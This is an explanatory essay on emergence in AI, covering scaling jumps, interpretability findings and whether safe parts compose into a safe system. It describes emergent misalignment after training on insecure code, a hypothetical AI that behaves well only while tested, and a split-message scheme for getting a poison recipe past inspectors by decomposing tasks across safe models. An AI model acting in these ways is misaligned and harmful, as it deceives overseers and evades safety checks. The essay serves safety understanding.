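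*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a LessWrong post by DragonGod, applies the test to the sentence "The quicksort algorithm is a recursive algorithm." Quicksort is recursive because it sorts a list by applying itself to smaller lists. Deleting "recursive" loses information, though nobody could write the program from that word alone. DragonGod thinks "emergent" is informative in the same way, because calling a property of a whole emergent means that the parts don't have it even slightly. On this definition, "consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" predicts that no neuron is conscious, and finding a conscious neuron would refute it. The consciousness of a hive mind with conscious members would not be emergent.

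One commenter replies that the definition is too broad. By that definition, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a brain, since no brain cell weighs that much, and being able to run Windows is an emergent property of a computer. Another commenter thinks the computer example shows why the word is useful, because someone building a computer from separate parts has to remember that a better processor is useless if it doesn't fit the socket. The first commenter agrees that such interactions matter but doesn't see what the word "emergent" adds.

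In 2009, Yudkowsky complained that defenders of "emergence" gave it a different meaning every time, and recommended that people say what they mean instead of using the word. *Emergence Spirals*, a more recent reply, narrows the term. The narrower meaning excludes the heat and noise of traffic, because they add no complexity to the system, but includes efficient networks of routes. The reply points out that slime moulds grow networks much like the Tokyo railway, although nobody plans them. One commenter objects that giving a different concept the same name doesn't answer a complaint about how people use the old one.

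We can follow his advice using DragonGod's definition. If an AI's harmfulness is emergent, then no single weight is harmful, so we can't remove the harm by finding a harmful weight and deleting it. But an AI's usefulness is emergent too, since no single weight can translate a sentence. DragonGod is right that "emergent" can have a clear meaning, but that meaning gives us no reason to think emergent systems are harder to control.

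Another use of "emergent" has more to do with control. Some people call a result emergent if nobody decides it centrally, as with market prices but not prices set by a government. Someone who wants to change an emergent price can't simply persuade an official, because no official sets it, but a tax or a subsidy will usually move it.

### Abilities that appear with size

In research on language models, "emergent" acquired a more specific meaning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

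*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. These models date from 2020, so the scores are out of date, but they show why people were surprised. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is slightly more than one doubling, and it added seven percentage points. Going from 13 to 175 billion is a little under four doublings, so anyone who expected the same gain from each doubling would have predicted about 32% for the largest model.

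Sudden gains in ability would support the argument that AI must be out of control much better than merely calling its behaviour "emergent" does. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning between one model and the next, we can learn little about the next model by testing the current one. But the claim that language models improve in this way could be false.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish the use of "emergent" for sudden gains in ability from its use for abilities that developers did not explicitly train a model to have, such as reasoning by analogy. How surprising these abilities are depends on what was in the training text. A model trained on thousands of worked sums has been trained in arithmetic, even if nobody intended it. They suggest that training on so much language may have implicitly programmed the models to do many such tasks. They would keep the word "emergent" for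 cases where a new coarse-grained description of the system predicts what it does. Emergence in this sense has nearly the opposite implication for control, because the system's behaviour can be predicted.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden gains often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a four-digit answer and scores a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability p, it scores the point with probability p⁴.

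| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all four right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 13% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 41% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |

The first and last columns change by the same amount in each row, while the middle column rises faster and faster. A researcher who tested only the models in the top and bottom rows and scored only whole answers would see accuracy jump from 6% to 66%.

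Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws, which describe how a network's average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as the network grows. In their illustration, a model with N parameters has a loss on each token of (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so for an answer of L tokens

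accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

A fall in the loss from 0.69 to 0.11, for example, raises the probability of each correct token from 50% to 90%. Accuracy rises more sharply for longer answers. As acknowledged in the study, the digits of a sum aren't independent, because a mistake in carrying can make the next digit wrong too. The approximation still matched the general shape of the published results.

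"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. It reports tests in which models in the GPT-3 family multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The jumps turned into steady improvement when answers were scored by how many corrections they needed instead of being marked right or wrong. The tests also used more questions, because a model that gets one problem in 200 right is more likely than not to score zero on a test of 100. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

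Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed signs of emergent abilities, and two methods accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent. One of the two gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the highest probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues also made an "emergent" ability appear in image-processing networks by scoring them strictly enough.

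Schaeffer suggests in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities, but the study doesn't quite support that. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the choice of score depends partly on what counts as mastering a task. If a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that manages each step half the time completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts, while a model that manages each step 90% of the time completes it in about 35% of attempts. This sudden increase in danger is real, whatever caused it. Testers who count only completed attacks can't see it coming, but they could if they measured the separate steps.

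### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions during their training and plotted the results against the models' loss instead of their size. Accuracy started to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. The same happened with two continuous scores, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the threshold holds for later models, developers could use the loss to tell when a known ability is about to appear. But they can't find the threshold for a new ability until some model has crossed it.

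*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained with different random seeds on adding numbers longer than those in the training data. To avoid an all-or-nothing score, the study measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly if the losses on the separate tokens do. The models still fell into two groups. An average over such models may therefore improve smoothly even though each model either has the ability or mostly lacks it. For a developer who trains one very large model, the average is a poor guide to which group that model will fall into.

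The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence in BIG-Bench can also miss a jump. It divides the overall gain by the square root of the median squared step between one model and the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the divisor is 10 and the result is 85/10 = 8.5. This falls below the threshold for emergence despite the 70-point jump. The survey also lists tasks as still showing jumps under other scores, including arithmetic with remainders and translation into phonetic symbols.

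*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same time. This pattern is harder to attribute to one badly chosen score. However, the evidence comes from small models, and a change in vocabulary is very different from a dangerous ability.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence supports a position between the two original ones, since scoring explains many of the published jumps but not all of them. For safety, whether developers can forecast a jump matters more than how steep it is, and researchers have made some progress on forecasting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which researchers give small models extra training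 on a task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this effect depends on the amount of extra training data, they can predict whether the ability will have appeared in models that use up to four times as much computing power.

That is a useful but rather short warning, since the addition model that scored 80% had about 13 times as many parameters as the one that scored 8%. Another method in the survey estimates the risk of rare harmful behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis, by using the worst results in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk in a sample up to 1,000 times larger. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have found nearly all the internal warning signs of new abilities by looking back over finished training runs. To show that a warning sign works, researchers need to use it to predict an ability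 before it appears.

### Emergence that makes a system easier to predict

Krakauer and colleagues think that most of this debate has little to do with emergence in the scientific sense. A program may fail every test until a programmer adds a missing loop, and then pass them all, but nobody needs a new kind of description to understand why. On their account, emergence requires at least that a few coarse-grained variables can replace the detail and still predict what the system does. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because the large-scale behaviour of steel is emergent in this sense. The change from a detailed description to a coarse one need not be sudden.

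Like Shalizi's definition, this one reverses premise 2 of the alarming argument, because emergence makes a system far easier to describe, predict and control. Without emergence, a bridge builder would have to keep track of every particle in the bridge. If a language model is emergent in this sense, someone who finds the right variables may be able to predict it without tracking billions of weights. If it isn't, there may be no such variables, and the model will be harder to predict. A person could therefore call a model emergent because nobody can predict it, while Krakauer and colleagues would, for much the same reason, deny that it is emergent.

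"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, as in water or air, the molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules, and large-scale order comes from their interactions. In "knowledge-in" emergence, as in an animal, an economy or a trained network, the system takes in much of its structure from its surroundings. In a network, training does this by adjusting every weight individually. Such a system may still have useful coarse-grained variables, but they don't arise automatically, and it could instead have absorbed a huge number of separate regularities. The paper doesn't claim to know which description is right for language models.

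Test scores can't show which of these has happened, because both kinds of network might score equally well. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network that it has formed such variables and uses them. They consider the existing evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete. They also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they understand as doing more with less. Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades without being intelligent in that sense. This distinction shouldn't reassure anyone about AI, because a machine could do harm through capability alone.

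### Adding selection to the argument

Defenders of the alarming argument can also repair it by adding a premise, as Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen do in an argument they call substrate-needs convergence. They imagine machines that maintain and replace their own parts without human help. Some parts will happen to have effects that help parts of their kind last or multiply, and these parts will become more common. Because artificial parts need very different conditions from people, Landry and Ellen expect this selection to push the machines towards making the Earth unliveable for people, whatever goals their designers gave them. They don't think any control system could catch all the small changes that lead to this outcome.

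This argument depends on selection, not on complexity itself. Selection requires that the parts vary and that the variants that spread pass on whatever made them spread. Many complex systems don't meet these conditions. The weights of a current chatbot don't undergo this kind of selection, because its developers copy the whole file at once and can check that the copy is exact.

One objection is that small errors need not compound. Suppose a repair system removes half the accumulated error in each round, and then one new unit of error appears. The error grows from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, but it never reaches 2. Digital storage can do better. If a machine keeps three copies of a bit, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and uses the majority value, the result will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

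Errors that help themselves spread are harder to deal with, because they multiply. A variant that multiplies 1% faster than its rivals in each generation doubles relative to them in about 70 generations. If the repair system removes more than about 1% of its copies per generation, the variant will die out instead. Landry and Ellen therefore have to show that, in the machines they have in mind, repair would be too slow or would miss the variants that matter.

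## Understanding: what the parts of a trained network have revealed

Krakauer and colleagues asked for evidence from inside a network that it has formed useful coarse-grained variables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it, look for this kind of evidence. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes, they have unusually complete access to what they study. They know every weight exactly, can calculate the network's output for any input, and can change any number inside it and run it again. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell of a body. Yet interpretability researchers usually don't know how the network performs a given task, because nobody designed its method.

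Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the gap with three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). A shop till can serve as an example:

1. The computational level covers what the machine achieves and why that is the right thing to achieve. A till adds up prices because the customer owes the total.
2. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the way the machine represents its inputs and outputs. A till might add decimal digits from right to left and carry.
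3. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, such as gears or chips.

Someone could know the position of every gear in a till without realising that it carries digits when it adds. Similarly, researchers know nearly everything about a neural network's implementation, which consists of multiplying and adding numbers on a chip, but they usually don't know the algorithm. The statement that a system's parts determine its behaviour is true at the implementation level, and it would stay true even if nobody ever found the algorithm.

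### A network that adds by turning in a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered in unusual detail the algorithm that one small network had learned. They trained the network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

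The network was a very small transformer, the design behind most language models. It took two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

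A person would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network treats each number as a turn around a circle. It uses several circles, each with its own whole number k, called a frequency, and on each circle one step is an angle of w = 2πk/113. Since 113 steps make exactly k full turns, turning 150 steps ends at the same point as turning 37 steps, and the circle takes care of the remainder. The algorithm has four steps:

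1. For each frequency, look up the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where a and b are the two inputs.
2. Combine them into the sine and cosine of the total turn:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, turn back by c steps:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. Add up the results for all the frequencies, and choose the answer with the highest total.

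A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. In step 3 this happens only if c is the right answer. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows step 4 for 100 + 50 and three possible answers, counting each frequency equally for simplicity.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
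| 37 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

45 would score almost as well as 37 if the network used only frequency 14. The other frequencies separate the two, because a wrong answer that nearly fits one circle fits some of the others badly.

Nobody wrote this procedure into the network, so the researchers had to find it in the weights. They started with the table of numbers in which the network looks up its inputs, and used a Fourier transform to split those numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any notable degree, and the later stages made significant use of five. The network's final weights turn the activity of its 512 neurons into scores. The researchers could reproduce these weights from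 the sines and cosines of those five frequencies, with an error under 0.55%. That gave them ten patterns of neuron activity to look for, two for each frequency. When they measured how strongly each pattern was present for every pair of inputs, the results closely followed the formulas in step 2.

A regular pattern might be a by-product that doesn't help produce the answer, so the researchers removed or kept different parts and measured the loss (lower is better).

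| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns from the neurons | 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network did worse than guessing among the 113 answers with equal probability, which would give a loss of about 4.73. Keeping only the ten patterns made it perform slightly better than before. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm.

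Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track how it developed during training. They took earlier versions of the network, removed the five frequencies from their scores, and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the removal made little difference, so the network was relying on memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the removal increased the loss more and more, although the intact network still answered the training pairs correctly and the unseen pairs badly. The circle method was already in place when accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose. The training procedure also pushed the weights towards smaller values. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so training gradually removed the memorised answers.

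This ability appeared suddenly, but its cause developed gradually. The researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to watch. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work for a tiny network and a single task.

### "There is a mechanism" and "this is the mechanism"

Before examining the network, the researchers already knew that some mechanism inside it produced its answers, and this was equally true when the network was memorising. But the claim that it adds by turning around five circles could have turned out false. If removing frequency 14 had changed nothing, the researchers would have had to revise that claim.

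Research on other networks shows that the claim could have been wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a different kind of network, which generates images of the answers. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites research that found that networks without attention, the component that carries information from one token to another, can do the same sums without using these identities. So someone who knows only that a network adds modulo 113 can't tell which method it uses.

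Correct outputs are not enough to confirm an explanation either. A list of all 12,769 answers would match the trained network's outputs every time without explaining how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require a faithful explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers, and they also require it to be falsifiable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, researchers have to change it or the way they divided up the network.

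Every network has some mechanism, so saying that one exists is no evidence about which network one has. The tautology objection applies to that claim, but not to the claim that a particular mechanism produces a particular behaviour, which is true of some networks and false of others. Knowing which mechanism produces a behaviour can help predict how a network will behave in cases nobody has tried. The network here answered the training pairs correctly after both 1,000 and 14,000 passes, but after 1,000 it was memorising and could be expected to fail on new pairs, and after 14,000 it was not.

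### Circuit tracing

Language models are much harder to analyse than the adding network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept a person can recognise, such as Texas.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model's computation. For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which features contributed to the answer and how those features affected one another. They then strengthened or weakened some of the features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph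 predicted.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, this change should have made no difference.

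Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are mostly the ones where the method worked. Even when it works, Anthropic says, it shows only part of what happens inside the model.

The graphs also take a long time to read, because people have to sort the features into groups by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave that job to a language model. On 100 prompts about capitals, it found the intermediate step in 97. This reduces the manual work, but it doesn't help with prompts whose graphs leave out whatever mattered.

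### Which models plan their rhymes

The same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the evidence of rhyme planning cited earlier against the claim that next-word predictors cannot plan. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line.

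In *Planning or Improvisation*, Jacopin (2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues weakened the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green". This changed the end of the line only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, so either the method missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

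Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the whole experiment, because the company has not released the model or the network of features. Other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models whose weights are public, and their results differ.

Whether a model plans its rhymes depends largely on what counts as a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan*, distinguish between information that is present at the line break and information that the model uses, since a model can contain information it doesn't use. To test for presence, they trained a simple program to guess the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. This worked in three families of models, and better in larger ones. To test for use, they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different coming rhyme. Of the more than ten sizes of model they tried, only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with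 27 billion weights, depended on the activity at the line break.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass* uses a stricter test, which counts a model as planning only if a single representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. In rhyming couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large models seldom shape the rest of the line to lead up to it.

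Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In the most direct experiment, he stopped each poem at a line break, added a feature for a new word, and let the model write the next line. One model started the line with the new word in 703 of 720 attempts, but the added feature didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the added word, "around", and still rhymes with the original poem.

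This result might mean only that he had the wrong features, so he ran another test that didn't use features. He took two poems, identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the model's entire state at the line break from one into the other. The next line rhymed with the other poem's word in 11 of 1,260 attempts, compared with 4 when he copied nothing. The experiment could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines.

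Jacopin says that he failed to recover the mechanism in these models, not that he refuted the claim about Claude. His models are probably hundreds of times smaller, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, find that planning becomes stronger as models grow, so the small models may produce rhymes without planning them in advance. He also shows how easily such work can go wrong. An earlier version of his analysis measured the wrong place in the model and reported active rhyme features, but when he corrected the mistake, their activity was exactly zero.

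Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *What's the plan* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". This feature was also active at the line break where a rhyme had to follow. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size, was not active there. The evidence so far suggests that some language models plan their rhymes and others do not, although all of them write one token at a time.

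### A feature that predicts misbehaviour

The best-known case of a feature that bears on danger involves a surprising effect of training. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on programs with hidden security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure programs, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

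Later that year, researchers at OpenAI compared the features of models before and after such training. Several features had become more active, which they called "persona" features because they seemed to correspond to kinds of character. The most important one was normally active in passages such as quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in a model that already misbehaved. Its activity also helped predict which models would misbehave broadly after narrow training. Further training on a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour undid most of the damage.

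The feature is more active in the retrained GPT-4o than in the original, so this fact about parts does distinguish one model from another. However, the researchers already knew that some of the models misbehaved and went looking for the difference. It is harder to know whether a similar feature would reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

### Whether mechanisms are the right level

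Some researchers who worry about AI think this line of work is a poor use of resources. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes this case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Large networks are complex systems too, he argues, so researchers should study them from the top down, starting with patterns of activity that spread across many neurons.

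His main argument is that the weights of an advanced model, which fill terabytes, are hard to compress into an explanation short enough to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, he suggests, a much simpler model could probably do the same job. This is true of the adding network, where four lines of trigonometry with five frequencies can replace more than 200,000 weights. Nobody expects to replace a large language model like that, but an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to cover everything else the model does.

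Hendrycks's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components accounted for less of the model's performance, so anyone who had relied on the first explanation would have been too confident.

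He also points to the field's record. One popular method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but the highlighted parts hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, a leading technique for finding features, after they did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks concluded in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". The following month, OpenAI published its work on persona features, which it had found with sparse autoencoders. One success doesn't overturn the record, but it makes his conclusion look too strong.

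Hendrycks and his opponents are also closer than the title of his article suggests. The top-down methods he recommends measure and change what happens inside a network too. A persona feature is a pattern across many neurons that predicts something about the model as a whole. They disagree mainly about how much detail below the level of such patterns is worth having.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more generally that an advanced AI interacting with its surroundings will probably be computationally irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict it is to run it in the same surroundings. As a warning, it cites the Human Brain Project, which cost $1.6 billion and, according to the essay, failed to build an accurate brain simulation from the bottom up. It argues that we are likely to gain more from simple measures, such as limiting what an AI can do,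 and from experiments in secure conditions like those biologists use to study dangerous viruses.

Commenters reply that coarser predictions would be enough. One of them imagines finding a part of an AI that checks whether the AI is still being tested. If changing that part's output made the AI behave very differently, researchers would have learned something important without predicting a single sentence of its output. He admits that this is optimistic, but he wants this kind of finding because an AI that behaves well only during tests will pass them. To catch it by testing alone, people would have to trick it into acting as if the test were over.

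Another commenter, who has worked in neuroscience, explains why a network should be easier to study than a brain. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers studying a network can read every weight and activation at once, run the same experiment on identical copies, and look up the training data. The essay's author replies that these advantages will speed up the work without removing irreducibility. That may be true, but the essay doesn't show that the questions people care about fall outside Wolfram's pockets of reducibility.

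A third commenter instead challenges the optimists, arguing that some harms might arise from long chains of effects between an AI and the world, and that nobody could identify these harms from the AI's weights, however well they understood the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a version of this limit, saying that mechanistic explanations cover the network, not the whole deployed system or the other AIs it interacts with.

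Ayonrinde and Jaburi also identify an assumption on which the whole field depends, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour or, in a weaker version, most of it. A network may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these, given a good explanation and enough time, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", might be impossible for people to grasp. They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they say researchers should consider changing direction if someone shows that even the weaker version is false.

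The adding network is mildly encouraging on this point. Its method was strange to the people who found it, since hardly anyone adds by trigonometry, but they could understand it once they saw it. However, their task had a known right answer, and the mathematics they needed was already centuries old. There might be no existing mathematics for a concept that is useful for predicting text or designing proteins. Researchers can still measure how much of a network's behaviour they have failed to explain. Nanda and colleagues' formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, so they knew 5% was unexplained. Nobody can yet give such a figure for most of what a large language model does.

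## Composition: whether safe parts make a safe system

Even a complete explanation of one network would not cover what happens when people connect it to other things. Developers now turn many language models into agents. A program runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model specifies, such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results back to the model. Several agents may work together, while people set their tasks and check their work. The parts of such a system are whole models, agents, tools and people. A developer who has tested each part would like to conclude that the system is safe.

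Safe parts guarantee a safe system only if safety is a compositional property, meaning that a whole must have it if every part does. Being wooden is compositional, because a table made only of wooden parts is wooden, but being light enough to carry is not, because a person can carry any brick of a house but not the house. People commit the fallacy of composition when they assume without checking that safety is compositional, as when they infer that AI is harmless because arithmetic is harmless.

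Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that safety is not compositional, because agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. They also show that the halting problem applies once a single model is given a computer, because a model that can write and run programs can start any computation. In their simplest example, an agent runs a dangerous program if and only if another program stops, much as in the earlier proof about containing a superintelligence.

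As before, this rules out only a perfect checker for all agents. Franco and Gershenson also acknowledge that the question becomes decidable if the agent has limited memory and running time, though deciding it may take far too long to be practical.

### A split message and a vote

Two small calculations show why tests of separate parts can fail. Suppose a smuggler wants to get a one-bit message past inspectors. He tosses a fair coin, writes the result as 0 or 1, and gives it to one courier. He gives a second courier the same digit if the message is 0 and the opposite digit if it is 1.

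| Message | Coin toss (courier A) | Courier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the message is, couriers A and B are each equally likely to carry 0 or 1. An inspector who stops only one of them therefore learns nothing about the message (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). Anyone who meets both couriers can read the message, which is 0 if their digits match and 1 if they differ. The smuggler can send a longer message by making a new toss for each bit. If the message is the recipe for a poison, each courier's list is as harmless as a list of coin tosses, and no inspection of one list alone would reveal the recipe.

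One such case is enough to refute the claim that harmless parts always make a harmless whole, though it doesn't show that AI systems usually combine like this. Something similar happens with language models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Erik Jones and others, who showed that a person with bad intentions can get knowledge out of a combination of safe models by breaking up a task. A piece of a real task is not as well disguised as a coin toss, so it may still give the model that receives it some clue to the whole task.

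A vote shows how much the connections matter when the parts stay the same. Three components answer a yes-or-no question, each of them is wrong 10% of the time, and the system gives the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the components always err together, perhaps because they are copies of one program, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the vote achieves nothing. Other patterns give other results.

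| When the errors happen | Each component is wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 10% | 0% |
| Independently | 10% | 2.8% |
| Always all three together | 10% | 10% |
| Always exactly two together | 10% | 15% |

In the last row, each of the three possible pairs errs together 5% of the time. Each component belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong whenever any pair is, which is 15% of the time, so the system that votes is wrong more often than a single component.

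An engineer who tested the components one at a time would get the same results for all four systems. As with the pairs of particles, facts about each part taken separately don't determine what the whole will do. To tell the systems apart, the engineer has to give the components the same questions and count how often they fail together.

### Leveson on reliability

Safety engineers dealt with this problem long before chatbots existed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, to AI. The first is that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

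A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A railway signal that often breaks down, but always turns red when it does, is unreliable but safe. A reliable component can also be unsafe. In May 2016 a Tesla running on its Autopilot feature did not brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. American investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. So the accident could happen even if the software worked as designed, because a driver relied on it where trucks cross.

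Leveson therefore looks for hazards in the system as a whole rather than in its components. She defines a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to an accident when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. Designers then look for constraints that keep the system out of such states. Dobbe suggests, for example, that if Tesla can't make its vision software detect trucks crossing the road, it should restrict the software to situations where its mistakes aren't dangerous.

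Dobbe counts the people and institutions around the software as part of the system. Developers may adjust a crime-prediction program until it passes their tests for bias. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and developers who retrain the program on those arrests will build the old pattern into its new predictions. Nobody would find this loop by examining the program alone.

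One can take Leveson's lesson too far, since a test of one component can still change the odds that the whole system is dangerous. A car that fails a brake test, for example, is more likely to be dangerous. An analysis that covers police forces and courts is also much harder to carry out and check than a test of a program. Dobbe accepts that developers won't control every condition that leads to an accident, so he wants the analysis to settle which institutions are responsible for the conditions they don't control.

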